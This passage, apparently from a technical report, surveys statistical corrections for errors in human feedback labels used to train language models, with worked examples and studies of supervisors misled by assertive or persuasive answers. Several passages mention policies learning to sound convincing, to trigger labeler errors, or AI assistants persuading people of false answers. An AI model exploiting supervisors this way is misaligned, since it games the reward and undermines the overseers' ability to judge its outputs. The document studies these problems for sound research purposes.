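Zhu and Kang found much the same with human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a public dataset in which annotators had translated questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction didn't consistently help, and with one large model it did significantly worse than plain GRPO. These annotators wrote reference answers and didn't judge a model's outputs, but their errors probably resemble a supervisor's more closely than random flips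 do, because mistakes are more likely on questions that are ambiguous or hard to translate.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that corrections of this type work when the error depends only on the true label and fail on wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. They found no test of either method against errors that the policy learns to trigger.

### How a correction can enlarge an error

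Return to the supervisors who compare correct answers with more confident wrong ones, and choose the wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Suppose that anyone who knew the subject would always choose the correct answer, so the true figure is zero. The developer believes that 20 percent of labels are random flips and applies the correction:

(0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.67

The corrected figure is 67 percent, which is further from the truth than the raw figure of 60 percent. If random flips had been the only problem, a recorded majority of 60 percent would have come from a larger true majority, so the correction moves every recorded preference away from one half, including the mistaken ones.

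The gap in favor of the wrong answer rises from 0.41 to 0.69. With τ = 0.1, policy training then multiplies the wrong answer's odds by 1,024 instead of 58.

Measuring the overall error rate more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the developer needs the error rate for this kind of pair. In the earlier example, such pairs made up a tenth of the data and 60 percent of their labels were wrong, compared with 15 percent of all labels. Correcting with the overall rate gives (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 64 percent. Correcting with the rate for these pairs gives (0.60 − 0.60) / (1 − 1.20), which is zero, the correct value.

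### Error rates that vary by item

If the developer knows f(x) and m(x) for every item, both corrections still work. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the backward correction, in which each item has its own error matrix. The variance is then highest where supervisors are least reliable. In the example with confident and plain answers, J was 0.25 for the confident ones, so the correction multiplies the variance of their approval rate by 16.

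Nobody knows the error rates for every item, so Xu and colleagues estimate them during training. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability ε(x), which a logistic regression predicts from features of the pair. The features are the lengths of the two answers, how probable the policy finds them, and the scores it gives them. The loss for a recorded preference is

−log[(1 − ε(x)) × p + ε(x) × (1 − p)]

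which is the forward correction with a different rate for each pair. If ε(x) is one half, the label has no effect. If ε(x) is higher than that, the label counts as evidence for the opposite preference. Training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a public preference dataset by flipping labels according to features of each pair. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model and measured the percentage of held-out pairs it ordered correctly.

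| Flipped labels | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

Robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO when flips were rare, even though the flips weren't random, but worse when they reached 40 percent. FA-DPO lost little accuracy at any level. However, the test favored FA-DPO because the artificial flips followed a rule that it could largely learn. A label was flipped whenever the output of a logistic model passed a threshold, and that model had the same general form as the one FA-DPO fits. With no artificial flips, FA-DPO ordered more pairs correctly than DPO, but an AI judge preferred its answers about as often as DPO's.

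The method replaces known error rates with assumptions about where errors come from. Xu and colleagues assume that labelers first form a sound preference, which an external factor, such as distraction, then flips. This assumption doesn't fit a supervisor who sincerely believes a persuasive wrong answer.

Their guarantees also depend on one another. The policy converges to the right preferences if the flip model is accurate, and the flip model converges if the policy already predicts the true preferences. To get started, they rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. This is reasonable for random errors, but a bias that most supervisors share is itself a general pattern, so the policy will learn it early.

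The choice of features also limits the method, because they include how much two answers differ in length but not which one is longer. Suppose labelers favor long answers, so they are usually right when the longer answer is better and usually wrong when the shorter one is. The flip model must still give the same error rate to two pairs with the same lengths and other features, even if the longer answer is better in one pair and the shorter answer is better in the other. A developer could let the rate depend on which answer is longer. The loss could then represent a bias toward length, but the labels would fit equally well if length really did make answers better.

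## Whether human labeling errors meet the conditions

The corrections described so far require two conditions. Errors must depend only on the true label, unless the developer knows how they vary from item to item, and the developer must know how large the errors are. No published study appears to measure how often human labels fail these conditions across datasets. The few studies that compare people's verdicts with trusted answers mostly suggest that errors depend on something besides the true label, such as how assertive an answer sounds or how well the evaluator knows the subject. Researchers have often measured which answers people prefer, but seldom whether those choices were wrong.

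### Testing for differential error

A developer who has reference labels for some items can test whether the errors are differential, provided the reference labels don't share the bias. The simplest test is to subtract the reference label from the human label and regress this error on features such as length or tone. But with verdicts, this can show a bias that doesn't exist. In the earlier example with f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, supervisors approved 41 percent of one kind of answer when 30 percent were good, and 83 percent of another kind when 90 percent were good. The average error is +11 points for the first kind and −7 points for the second, even though the error rates are the same. The averages differ because the first kind has more bad answers to approve by mistake and the second has more good answers to reject by mistake.

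The test therefore has to hold the true label fixed. For a feature z, the developer can fit the logistic regression

log-odds of approval = a + b × reference label + c × z + d × (reference label × z)

Among bad answers, where the reference label is 0, c measures whether labelers approve those with the feature more often. Among good answers, c + d measures the same thing. If the error is nondifferential, c and d are both zero.

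For preferences, the developer can code the reference label as +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better, and let z be the difference between the two answers, such as how many more words A has:

log-odds of choosing A = b × reference label + c × z

A positive c means that labelers choose the longer answer more often than the reference labels can explain. This could happen even if length misleads no one. Longer answers may win by wider margins than shorter ones do, in which case labelers who ignore length but are unreliable on close calls would make more mistakes when the shorter answer is better. A correction has to allow for that pattern whatever its cause. The developer can look for the cause by running the rewriting experiment described earlier and assigning the versions to labelers at random.

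The test also needs many reference labels, because only wrong answers provide information about f. Suppose supervisors approve 20 percent of plain wrong answers and 30 percent of confident wrong ones. The developer needs about 290 wrong answers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If one answer in five is wrong, that takes about 2,900 reference labels. A test on a few hundred labels that finds no bias is weak evidence that the error is nondifferential, and it covers only the features the developer thought to include.

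### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured differential error by varying the tone of answers. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and unsure in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

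| Tone requested | Crowdworkers flagged an error | Researchers found an error | Largest share of errors that crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most. The last column divides the first rate by the second, which assumes that every flag was right. Even on that assumption, which favors the crowdworkers, they passed roughly 43 percent of the factually wrong answers written in a cautious tone and 91 percent of those written in an assertive tone. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to score assertive answers as more accurate.

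The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the five styles, each style had about 60, so the figure for cautious answers comes from fewer than ten errors. Crowdworkers undercounted errors by 17 points more in assertive answers than in cautious ones, with a rough 95 percent interval of 2 to 32 points. The reference labels also came from the people who proposed the hypothesis. The figures are good evidence against nondifferential error but too imprecise to use in a correction.

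The crowdworkers also marked off-topic answers as less factual, although being off topic did not make the answers any less factual. These answers, which a model had written for different prompts, were included as an attention check. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence each specific judgment.

A separate group rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded, and longer answers scored higher until they became repetitive. Neither result shows an error, because better answers may also sound more assertive or need more words.

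### What people prefer and what models learn from them

Studies of preference models can give a misleading impression of human bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more structured, more flattering or more reliant on jargon. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority choice. The preference models they tested disagreed with that majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

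The study measures the models' errors against the human majority, so its result is not an error rate for human labels. The result may also overstate the models' errors. Where people are evenly split, the majority of three is close to random, and any model would disagree with it about half the time.

On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the added features. The average correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

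The reward models' training labels did favor some of these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data and treated the recorded choices as human. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, models preferred the structured version 89.5 percent of the time. The two sets of pairs differ, so these figures don't measure exactly how much the models exaggerated the pattern in their labels.

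The researchers then tried to remove the models' preferences by adding training pairs in which the answer with the feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The reward models hadn't overvalued those two features, so the correction biased them against both.

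Developers should measure a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, before correcting for it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes a dataset in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 percent.

Preferences can also depend on what labelers believe about the model in training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives perfectly. In the paper's human study, priming people to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave. A mistaken belief shared by all the labelers on a project would therefore cause systematic error.

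### Verdicts on answers that people cannot check

Verdicts are easier to study because some questions have known answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied the subjects but generally couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. They were randomly assigned to five conditions of 25 people each, which differed in what appeared alongside the answer.

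| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (f) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| An argument that it is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

The participants accepted about half of the wrong answers in every condition. When they saw only the answer, they did little better than chance. J was only 0.21 in the best conditions, so a correction would multiply the variance of an estimated approval rate by about 23.

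The evidence that the explanations changed the error rates is weaker. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so even the largest difference in wrong answers accepted, 11 points, could be due to chance. Seeing the model's full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points, about twice the standard error. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed, from 54.2 to 54.0 percent, so the table fits better with the traces helping people recognize correct answers.

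The error rates varied much more with how helpful participants found the reasoning. The published figures imply that those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted about 84 percent of wrong answers, compared with 22 percent for those who didn't. But participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdicts, so accepting an answer may have made the reasoning seem helpful.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion directly. Participants discussed questions with AI assistants that argued for assigned answers, some of them false. The assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for true answers. But the odds of persuading a participant were about 15 times higher for an assistant that had been helpful in earlier trials than for one that had been unhelpful, though the 95 percent interval is wide, at roughly 2 to 90. If labelers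 can tell which model wrote an answer, their errors may therefore depend on how good its earlier answers were. This is a reason to conceal the source and to expect error rates to change as a model improves.

### Expert and confident evaluators

People who know a subject make fewer mistakes about it, but expertise is hard to identify in a labeling workforce. When Palod and colleagues showed only the answer, participants who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The first group was probably small, since the researchers chose problems that participants were unlikely to know.

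*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern among specialists. Editors of biomedical ontologies, which are structured catalogs of scientific terms, scored definitions from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Human definitions averaged 4.07 and the best model's averaged 3.63. The gap grew with the evaluator's confidence, with a correlation of 0.97, and the least confident evaluators showed no preference for the human definitions. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it relates averages at only a few confidence levels, and the human definitions weren't necessarily right. Still, the pattern suggests that f is higher for evaluators working outside their specialty.

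Giving more weight to confident evaluators could amplify a policy's mistakes if the policy learns to sound convincing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) offers some support for such weighting, since confident participants in its quiz were more often right. But persuasion also raised confidence. Participants who answered alone reported an average confidence of 66.5 percent, compared with about 79 percent for those paired with an AI persuader, and some of these persuaders were arguing for wrong answers.

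Self-declared expertise is also unreliable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for those who didn't and 80.8 percent for local students with relevant training. The labels were of ordinary text rather than a model's answers, but developers recruit many labelers in the same way.

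Without an answer key, researchers can only compare one group of labelers with another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on four sets of supportive conversations. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. They also agreed poorly with the experts about individual conversations, so they did not simply add the same amount to every rating. A constant bias like that would cancel whenever a developer compared two answers.

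### What agreement between labelers can show

The corrections also require the size of the error, and developers often try to judge it from how well labelers agree. For a numerical rating, we can write

rating = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for everyone who rates the item, so it cancels when we subtract one person's rating from another's. Half the average squared difference between two labelers' ratings therefore estimates the variance of the individual error but gives no information about the shared error.

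With verdicts, a shared mistake can even make the labels look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are good and 40 are bad, and that 20 of the bad ones are persuasive. On one team, every labeler marks the persuasive bad answers as good but makes no other mistakes. The labelers on a second team aren't fooled by those answers, but each makes random mistakes on 10 percent of all answers.

| | Team that believes persuasive answers | Team that makes random mistakes |
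|---|---|---|
| Two labelers agree | 100% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Labels that are wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong after a majority vote of five | 20% | 0.9% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who used it to choose a team would pick the one with twice as many errors, and voting cannot reduce those errors.

The usual method of estimating f and m from three labels per item fails in the same way. On the first team, every answer receives either three approvals or none, so the method estimates that f and m are both zero and that 80 percent of answers are good. The true share is 60 percent, and f is 0.5. SIMEX would have no random error to remove.

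If the members of the first team also make random mistakes on 10 percent of answers, they approve 74 percent. Comparing the three labels gives the 10 percent rate, and the correction gives (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 80 percent. This figure is still wrong because it reflects the labelers' mistaken beliefs.

When two labelers give opposite verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18 percent of answers, at least 9 percent of their labels are wrong. Agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate, because both labelers can be wrong about the same answer.

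Agreement scores can be high even when labelers miss most of what they are looking for. In a related experiment with a different set of answers, Hosking and colleagues reported agreement from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, another measure that adjusts for chance. AC1 tends to be high when labelers seldom flag anything. Two people who each flagged 15 percent of answers at random would score 0.66, so a score of 0.64 is little evidence that the crowdworkers found the factual errors. The ontology editors also scored definitions consistently, with coefficients of 0.74 to 0.80, although the least confident among them couldn't tell the two kinds of definition apart.

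### Experiments with feature-dependent noise

Human labels seldom come with reference labels, so some researchers simulate differential error. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used comparisons between short clips of movement to train simulated bodies to walk or run. A program that had access to the true reward labeled each pair. The researchers then flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels, either at random or in pairs with particular features.

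They trained mainly with RIME, a method designed to handle randomly flipped labels. RIME treats a label as suspect when it strongly contradicts the reward model's current prediction. The table gives the average final return (higher is better) on one task, in which a two-legged body learns to run.

| Which labels the researchers flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
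| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that differ in the force applied at the joints | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

Errors on similar movements did little more damage than random errors, probably because similar movements earn similar rewards, so it matters less which one the label prefers. Flipping the labels on pairs that the reward model was least able to separate did much more damage. RIME has trouble detecting these errors because neither label strongly contradicts a prediction near 50 percent. The researchers also reversed every label in the targeted group, as Wu did with close preference pairs, which is a harsher test than having a labeler guess on close calls.

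Results across all tasks are mixed. Li and colleagues emphasize that at 10 percent noise, targeted flips did worse than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons (83 percent). Based on their published averages, the count was 11 of 24 at 20 percent noise, 18 at 30 percent and 16 at 40 percent. The task mattered more than the amount of noise. Targeted flips did worse in 30 of 32 comparisons on the running task above, but in only 11 of 32 on a walking task. Each average comes from five runs that varied widely, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

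RIME also often did no better than three methods that do not remove noise. It failed to come first in 94 percent of comparisons on the running task and in 63 and 56 percent on the two walking tasks.

In one case, differential error was much less harmful than random error. The researchers used a small vision-language model to compare images of a pole balancing on a cart, and it chose wrongly in 45.8 percent of pairs. The policy trained on its choices had a return of −201, where zero is best. When labels were flipped at random at the same rate, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, so the policy could still learn from the clear comparisons.

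An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do. But these experiments used no human labels, and they mostly left out the kind of bias that Hosking and colleagues found. A supervisor who favors confident answers makes mistakes mainly when the confident answer is worse, whereas in all but one of the variants, the chance of a flip didn't depend on which movement was truly better.

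### What remains unmeasured

The table summarizes the evidence on features that researchers have linked to labeling errors. A measurement counts as evidence of error only if it includes reference labels.

| Feature | Verdicts | Preferences and quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | More missed errors | Higher ratings, error unknown |
| Type of explanation | Weak evidence of an effect | No known measurement |
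| Evaluator's knowledge | Fewer mistakes | Better discrimination, without an answer key |
| Length | No known measurement of error | Mixed associations, error unknown |
| Structure and jargon | No known measurement | Often chosen, error unknown |
| Fluency | Observation only | No known measurement |
| Evaluator's stress | No known measurement | Hypothesis only |

The evidence on fluency comes from *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), which followed evaluators through three rounds of scoring answers from several language models. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused correctness with other criteria, such as relevance and consistency. But the study changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so it can't isolate the effect of fluency.

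Other work proposes plausible mechanisms for bias but doesn't measure the error rates that a correction needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five testable predictions about stressed raters and a plan for an audit. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and less from preference ranking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that time pressure leads people to judge by superficial features, and that forcing a choice hides uncertainty. It recommends letting labelers answer "unsure".

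To estimate how often the conditions fail, researchers would need to collect reference labels on random samples from many datasets and measure the same features in each. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares features across several preference datasets, but without reference labels. Its results suggest that a single failure rate for all datasets would be of limited use. Structured formatting was relevant in 71 percent of comparisons from a public website where people vote between two models, but in only 20 percent of comparisons in PRISM, which concentrates on questions of values. People in PRISM tended to prefer the more polite answer, while voters on the website did not. An error model estimated on one of these datasets may therefore be wrong for the other.

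## Using a small trusted sample to correct many human labels

A developer who wants to correct human labels should measure their errors on the same data. The developer can do this by checking some of the answers more carefully, for instance by running the code or asking a specialist, and recording a reference label for each. If these answers are picked at random, a few hundred can correct an average over all the labels, whatever misled the supervisors, but correcting a reward model takes far more.

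The methods described here treat reference labels as true, which is a strong assumption.

### Internal and external validation samples

An internal validation sample is a subset of the main data in which answers labeled by supervisors also get a reference label. An external sample comes from another source, such as an earlier model's answers or a public dataset with known solutions. External samples are cheaper because a developer can reuse them, but the developer then has to assume transportability, meaning that the labeling errors measured in the external sample follow the same pattern in the main data. Hart and colleagues made this kind of assumption when they applied measurements from 47 people in Utrecht to a national cohort.

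Corrections differ in what must be the same in the trusted sample and the data being corrected. The Rogan–Gladen formula requires only that the labeler's error rates, f and m, be the same, so the share of good answers may differ. Error rates measured once can therefore be reused for a new model if the labeler makes errors at the same rates on that model's answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that shortcut with AI judges. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known solutions, and a judge model marked each answer right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's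 answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could be right for both. Human supervisors would cause the same problem if they found one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's.

### Choosing which answers to check

With an internal sample, the correction depends on which answers are checked. Answers that users complained about are easy to find, but they contain more mistakes than the rest, so a correction based on them would subtract too much.

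A developer may still have good reasons to check some kinds of answer more often. This does no harm if every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection, because the developer can weight each checked answer by one divided by that chance. In the earlier example, suppose there are 50,000 confident answers and 50,000 plain ones. Supervisors overrate the confident answers by about 48 points and underrate the plain ones by 8, so they approve about 70 percent overall when 50 percent are good. The developer checks 300 confident answers and 100 plain ones. A simple average over these 400 gives an error of 34 points and a 36 percent share of good answers. Counting each plain answer three times gives an error of 20 points and the correct share of 50 percent.

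Pinterest samples this way every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system favors items with many views and high risk scores, then weights the results to correct for this. For the same labeling cost, the share of violations in these samples is 6 to 11 times that in samples drawn by views alone. A small constant in the sampling formula gives even unscored items some chance of selection. A language model does most of the labeling, and people recheck a random part of the same sample, because error rates from a test set chosen for convenience may not apply to what users see.

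Sampling risky items too heavily can make an estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, drawing items in proportion to views times risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than that, because the estimate then depended on a few items that were unlikely to be drawn and so had very large weights.

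Epidemiologists have tried other designs. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, the study of visceral fat and waist circumference, also simulated studies of 650 people and compared three ways of choosing whom to measure properly:

- at random;
- in equal numbers from each tenth of the range of waist measurements (stratified sampling);
- only the people with the largest and smallest waists (extremes sampling).

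When the error was nondifferential and the validation sample was a tenth of the study, stratified sampling reduced the mean squared error of regression calibration by 31 percent on average compared with random sampling, and extremes sampling reduced it by 36 percent. With a validation sample of 40 percent, the reductions were only 10 and 12 percent. But both designs also introduced bias. In the worst case, where visceral fat had a very skewed distribution, their estimates were 24.5 percent too small, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 63 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for random sampling.

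The designs differed more when the error was differential. An analysis that used only the directly measured people had no bias under random sampling, but a bias of 10 percent under stratified sampling and 30 percent under extremes sampling. The figures above come from a version of regression calibration that keeps the direct measurement for everyone who has one. Its estimates were about 35 percent too high under every design. The standard version, which uses predicted values for everyone, gave estimates about 75 percent too high. Both did worse than no correction, which left a bias of 25 percent. None of these analyses used weights to account for people's chance of selection. Weights could have corrected the bias under stratified sampling, but not under extremes sampling, because people with average waists had no chance of being chosen. Weights would also fail for a developer who checks only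 the answers with the highest reward scores, because the other answers have no chance of being checked.

### Correcting an average

Let h be the human label on an answer and y the reference label. Since y = h − (h − y), averaging over all answers gives

share of good answers = average human label − average error

The developer knows the average human label exactly and can estimate the average error from a random sample. Subtracting the estimated error from the average label gives what statisticians call a difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). In most applications, a model produces the labels to be corrected and people supply the trusted ones. Here the labels to be corrected are ordinary human labels.

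Suppose supervisors approve 80 percent of 100,000 answers. The developer checks 400 of these answers at random and finds that supervisors wrongly approved 72 (18 percent) and wrongly rejected 12 (3 percent). The corrected estimate of the share that deserved approval is 80 − 18 + 3, or 65 percent.

The error h − y is 1, −1 or 0 for each checked answer. Its average is 0.15 and its variance is 0.21 − 0.15², or 0.1875. The standard error is √(0.1875 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 61 to 69 percent. Sampling variation in the 100,000 human labels would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

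This calculation needs only true reference labels and known chances of selection, not f or m. The corrected share would still be right on average even if all 72 wrongly approved answers were confident ones, came from a single topic, or followed a pattern that nobody has thought of.

### Comparison with Rogan–Gladen

The same 400 checks also provide error rates for the Rogan–Gladen formula. Supervisors approved 72 of 140 bad answers and rejected 12 of 260 good ones, so f is 0.51, m is 0.05 and J is 0.44. If supervisors also approved 80 percent of the checked answers, this formula gives 65 percent too, but its standard error is 3.9 points.

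To see why, we can write both methods as one formula:

estimate = share good among checked answers + λ × (share approved among all answers − share approved among checked answers)

If the random sample contains too many approved answers, the last term corrects for this, and λ sets the size of the correction. PPI uses λ = 1. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. With so few answers checked, that λ is very close to the share of approved answers that are good minus the share of rejected answers that are good, here 0.775 − 0.15 = 0.625. Rogan–Gladen is equivalent to using λ = 1/J.

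| Method | λ | Standard error | Reference labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels alone | 0 | 2.4 points | 400 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 2.0 points | 550 |
| PPI | 1 | 2.2 points | 485 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.27 | 3.9 points | 150 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does worse than ignoring the human labels entirely. Even with the best λ, the 100,000 human labels help only about as much as 150 more checks would.

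*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples when both use the same internal validation sample and J is positive. It also tests the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The votes served as the truth, two AI judges supplied the cheap labels, and the researchers treated a random tenth of the votes as known. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 percent intervals for a model's win rate had these average widths:

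- PPI++: 27 to 30 points
- PPI: 35 to 44 points
- Rogan–Gladen: 76 to 96 points

An interval 76 points wide is close to useless, but the judges' labels don't seem to have helped PPI++ much either. Each test had only 41 to 49 known votes, which by the standard formula would alone give an interval 23 to 26 points wide. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their labels could add little information.

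A poor labeler harms PPI++ less than Rogan–Gladen. As J approaches zero, the best λ also approaches zero and PPI++ falls back on the reference labels, while the 1/J factor in Rogan–Gladen grows without limit. But Fiedler points out that PPI++ needs new reference labels for every model. If the labels come from another model, only λ = 1/J avoids bias, and that makes PPI++ the same as Rogan–Gladen. Random selection makes PPI++ right on average over many samples, but any one sample can still mislead. On the biology questions, PPI++ with separate reference labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the 95 percent interval of 5.9 to 23.7 just missed the true difference of 4.8.

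### From an average to a regression

Correcting the average doesn't correct the differences between kinds of answer. In the example with two kinds of answer, subtracting the average error of 20 points from both gives 58 percent for confident answers and 42 percent for plain ones, but the true figures are 30 and 70. A reward model has to learn such differences, so the correction has to be worked out for individual answers.

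Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023 for text analysis in social science, does this by giving each answer a pseudo-outcome. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, state it as

pseudo-outcome = g + (r / π) × (y − g)

where g is a prediction of the reference label from the human label and the answer's features, π is the answer's chance of selection, and r is 1 if the developer checked the answer and 0 otherwise. An unchecked answer simply gets g. A checked answer gets g plus a greatly enlarged correction. The developer then fits the regression to the pseudo-outcomes as if they were true labels.

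Regression calibration would replace the human label with the prediction g, so errors in g would bias the result. DSL also uses g, but its corrections cancel those errors on average. Since r equals 1 with probability π, r/π averages 1, so the two g terms cancel and leave the average of y.

For example, suppose 90 percent of answers of some kind are good but g is only 0.6. The developer checks 10 of 2,500 such answers (one in 250) and finds nine good and one bad.

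| | Number | Pseudo-outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 2,490 | 0.6 | 1,494 |
| Checked and good | 9 | 100.6 | 905.4 |
| Checked and bad | 1 | −149.4 | −149.4 |
| All | 2,500 | 0.9 on average | 2,250 |

The estimated average is correct even though g was badly wrong, but it depends entirely on ten checks. If eight of the ten had been good, the estimate would have been 0.8.

A flexible prediction model can memorize the reference labels it was fitted to, which would make every y − g zero and remove the correction. DSL therefore splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model fitted to the other parts.

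PPI extends similarly to regressions. The developer computes the average loss with human labels. For each checked answer, the developer then subtracts the loss with the human label from the loss with the reference label, and adds the average of these differences to the first average. With the logistic loss, this is the same as DSL with the human label itself as g. Both methods allow differential error because neither assumes that g or h errs in any particular way.

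### How many reference labels a correction needs

With 400 checks, the average error had a standard error of 2.2 points. If the developer wants a separate correction for each of 50 equally common kinds of item, each kind gets only eight checks, and the standard error of its correction is √(0.1875 / 8), or 15 points. The average correction was also 15 points, so most of the separate corrections would be too imprecise to be useful. Reducing the standard error to 2.2 points for every kind would take 400 checks of each, or 20,000 in total.

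Assuming that the effects of features add up doesn't solve this problem. In a linear regression with k coefficients fitted to n checks, the average variance of the predicted corrections is about k × 0.1875 / n, so 50 coefficients fitted to about 400 checks also give a typical error of 15 points. At 400 checks per coefficient, a reward model whose last layer has 4,096 weights would need 1.6 million reference labels, many more than there are human labels to correct. Penalizing large coefficients reduces the number of reference labels needed, but it assumes that most features have little to do with the errors.

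Correcting a bias that the developer already suspects takes far fewer checks. With 200 checks on confident answers and 200 on plain ones, the standard errors are 3.7 and 3.1 points, easily small enough to show that the plain answers are better.

Studies of text analysis agree that these corrections are safe but often imprecise. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses on 37 annotation tasks, treating human annotations as the truth. Using 100 human annotations alone, they found effects that weren't there about 10 percent of the time. Combining human and model annotations without correction raised this to 30 to 40 percent. Corrections such as DSL brought false findings down to the intended rate, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

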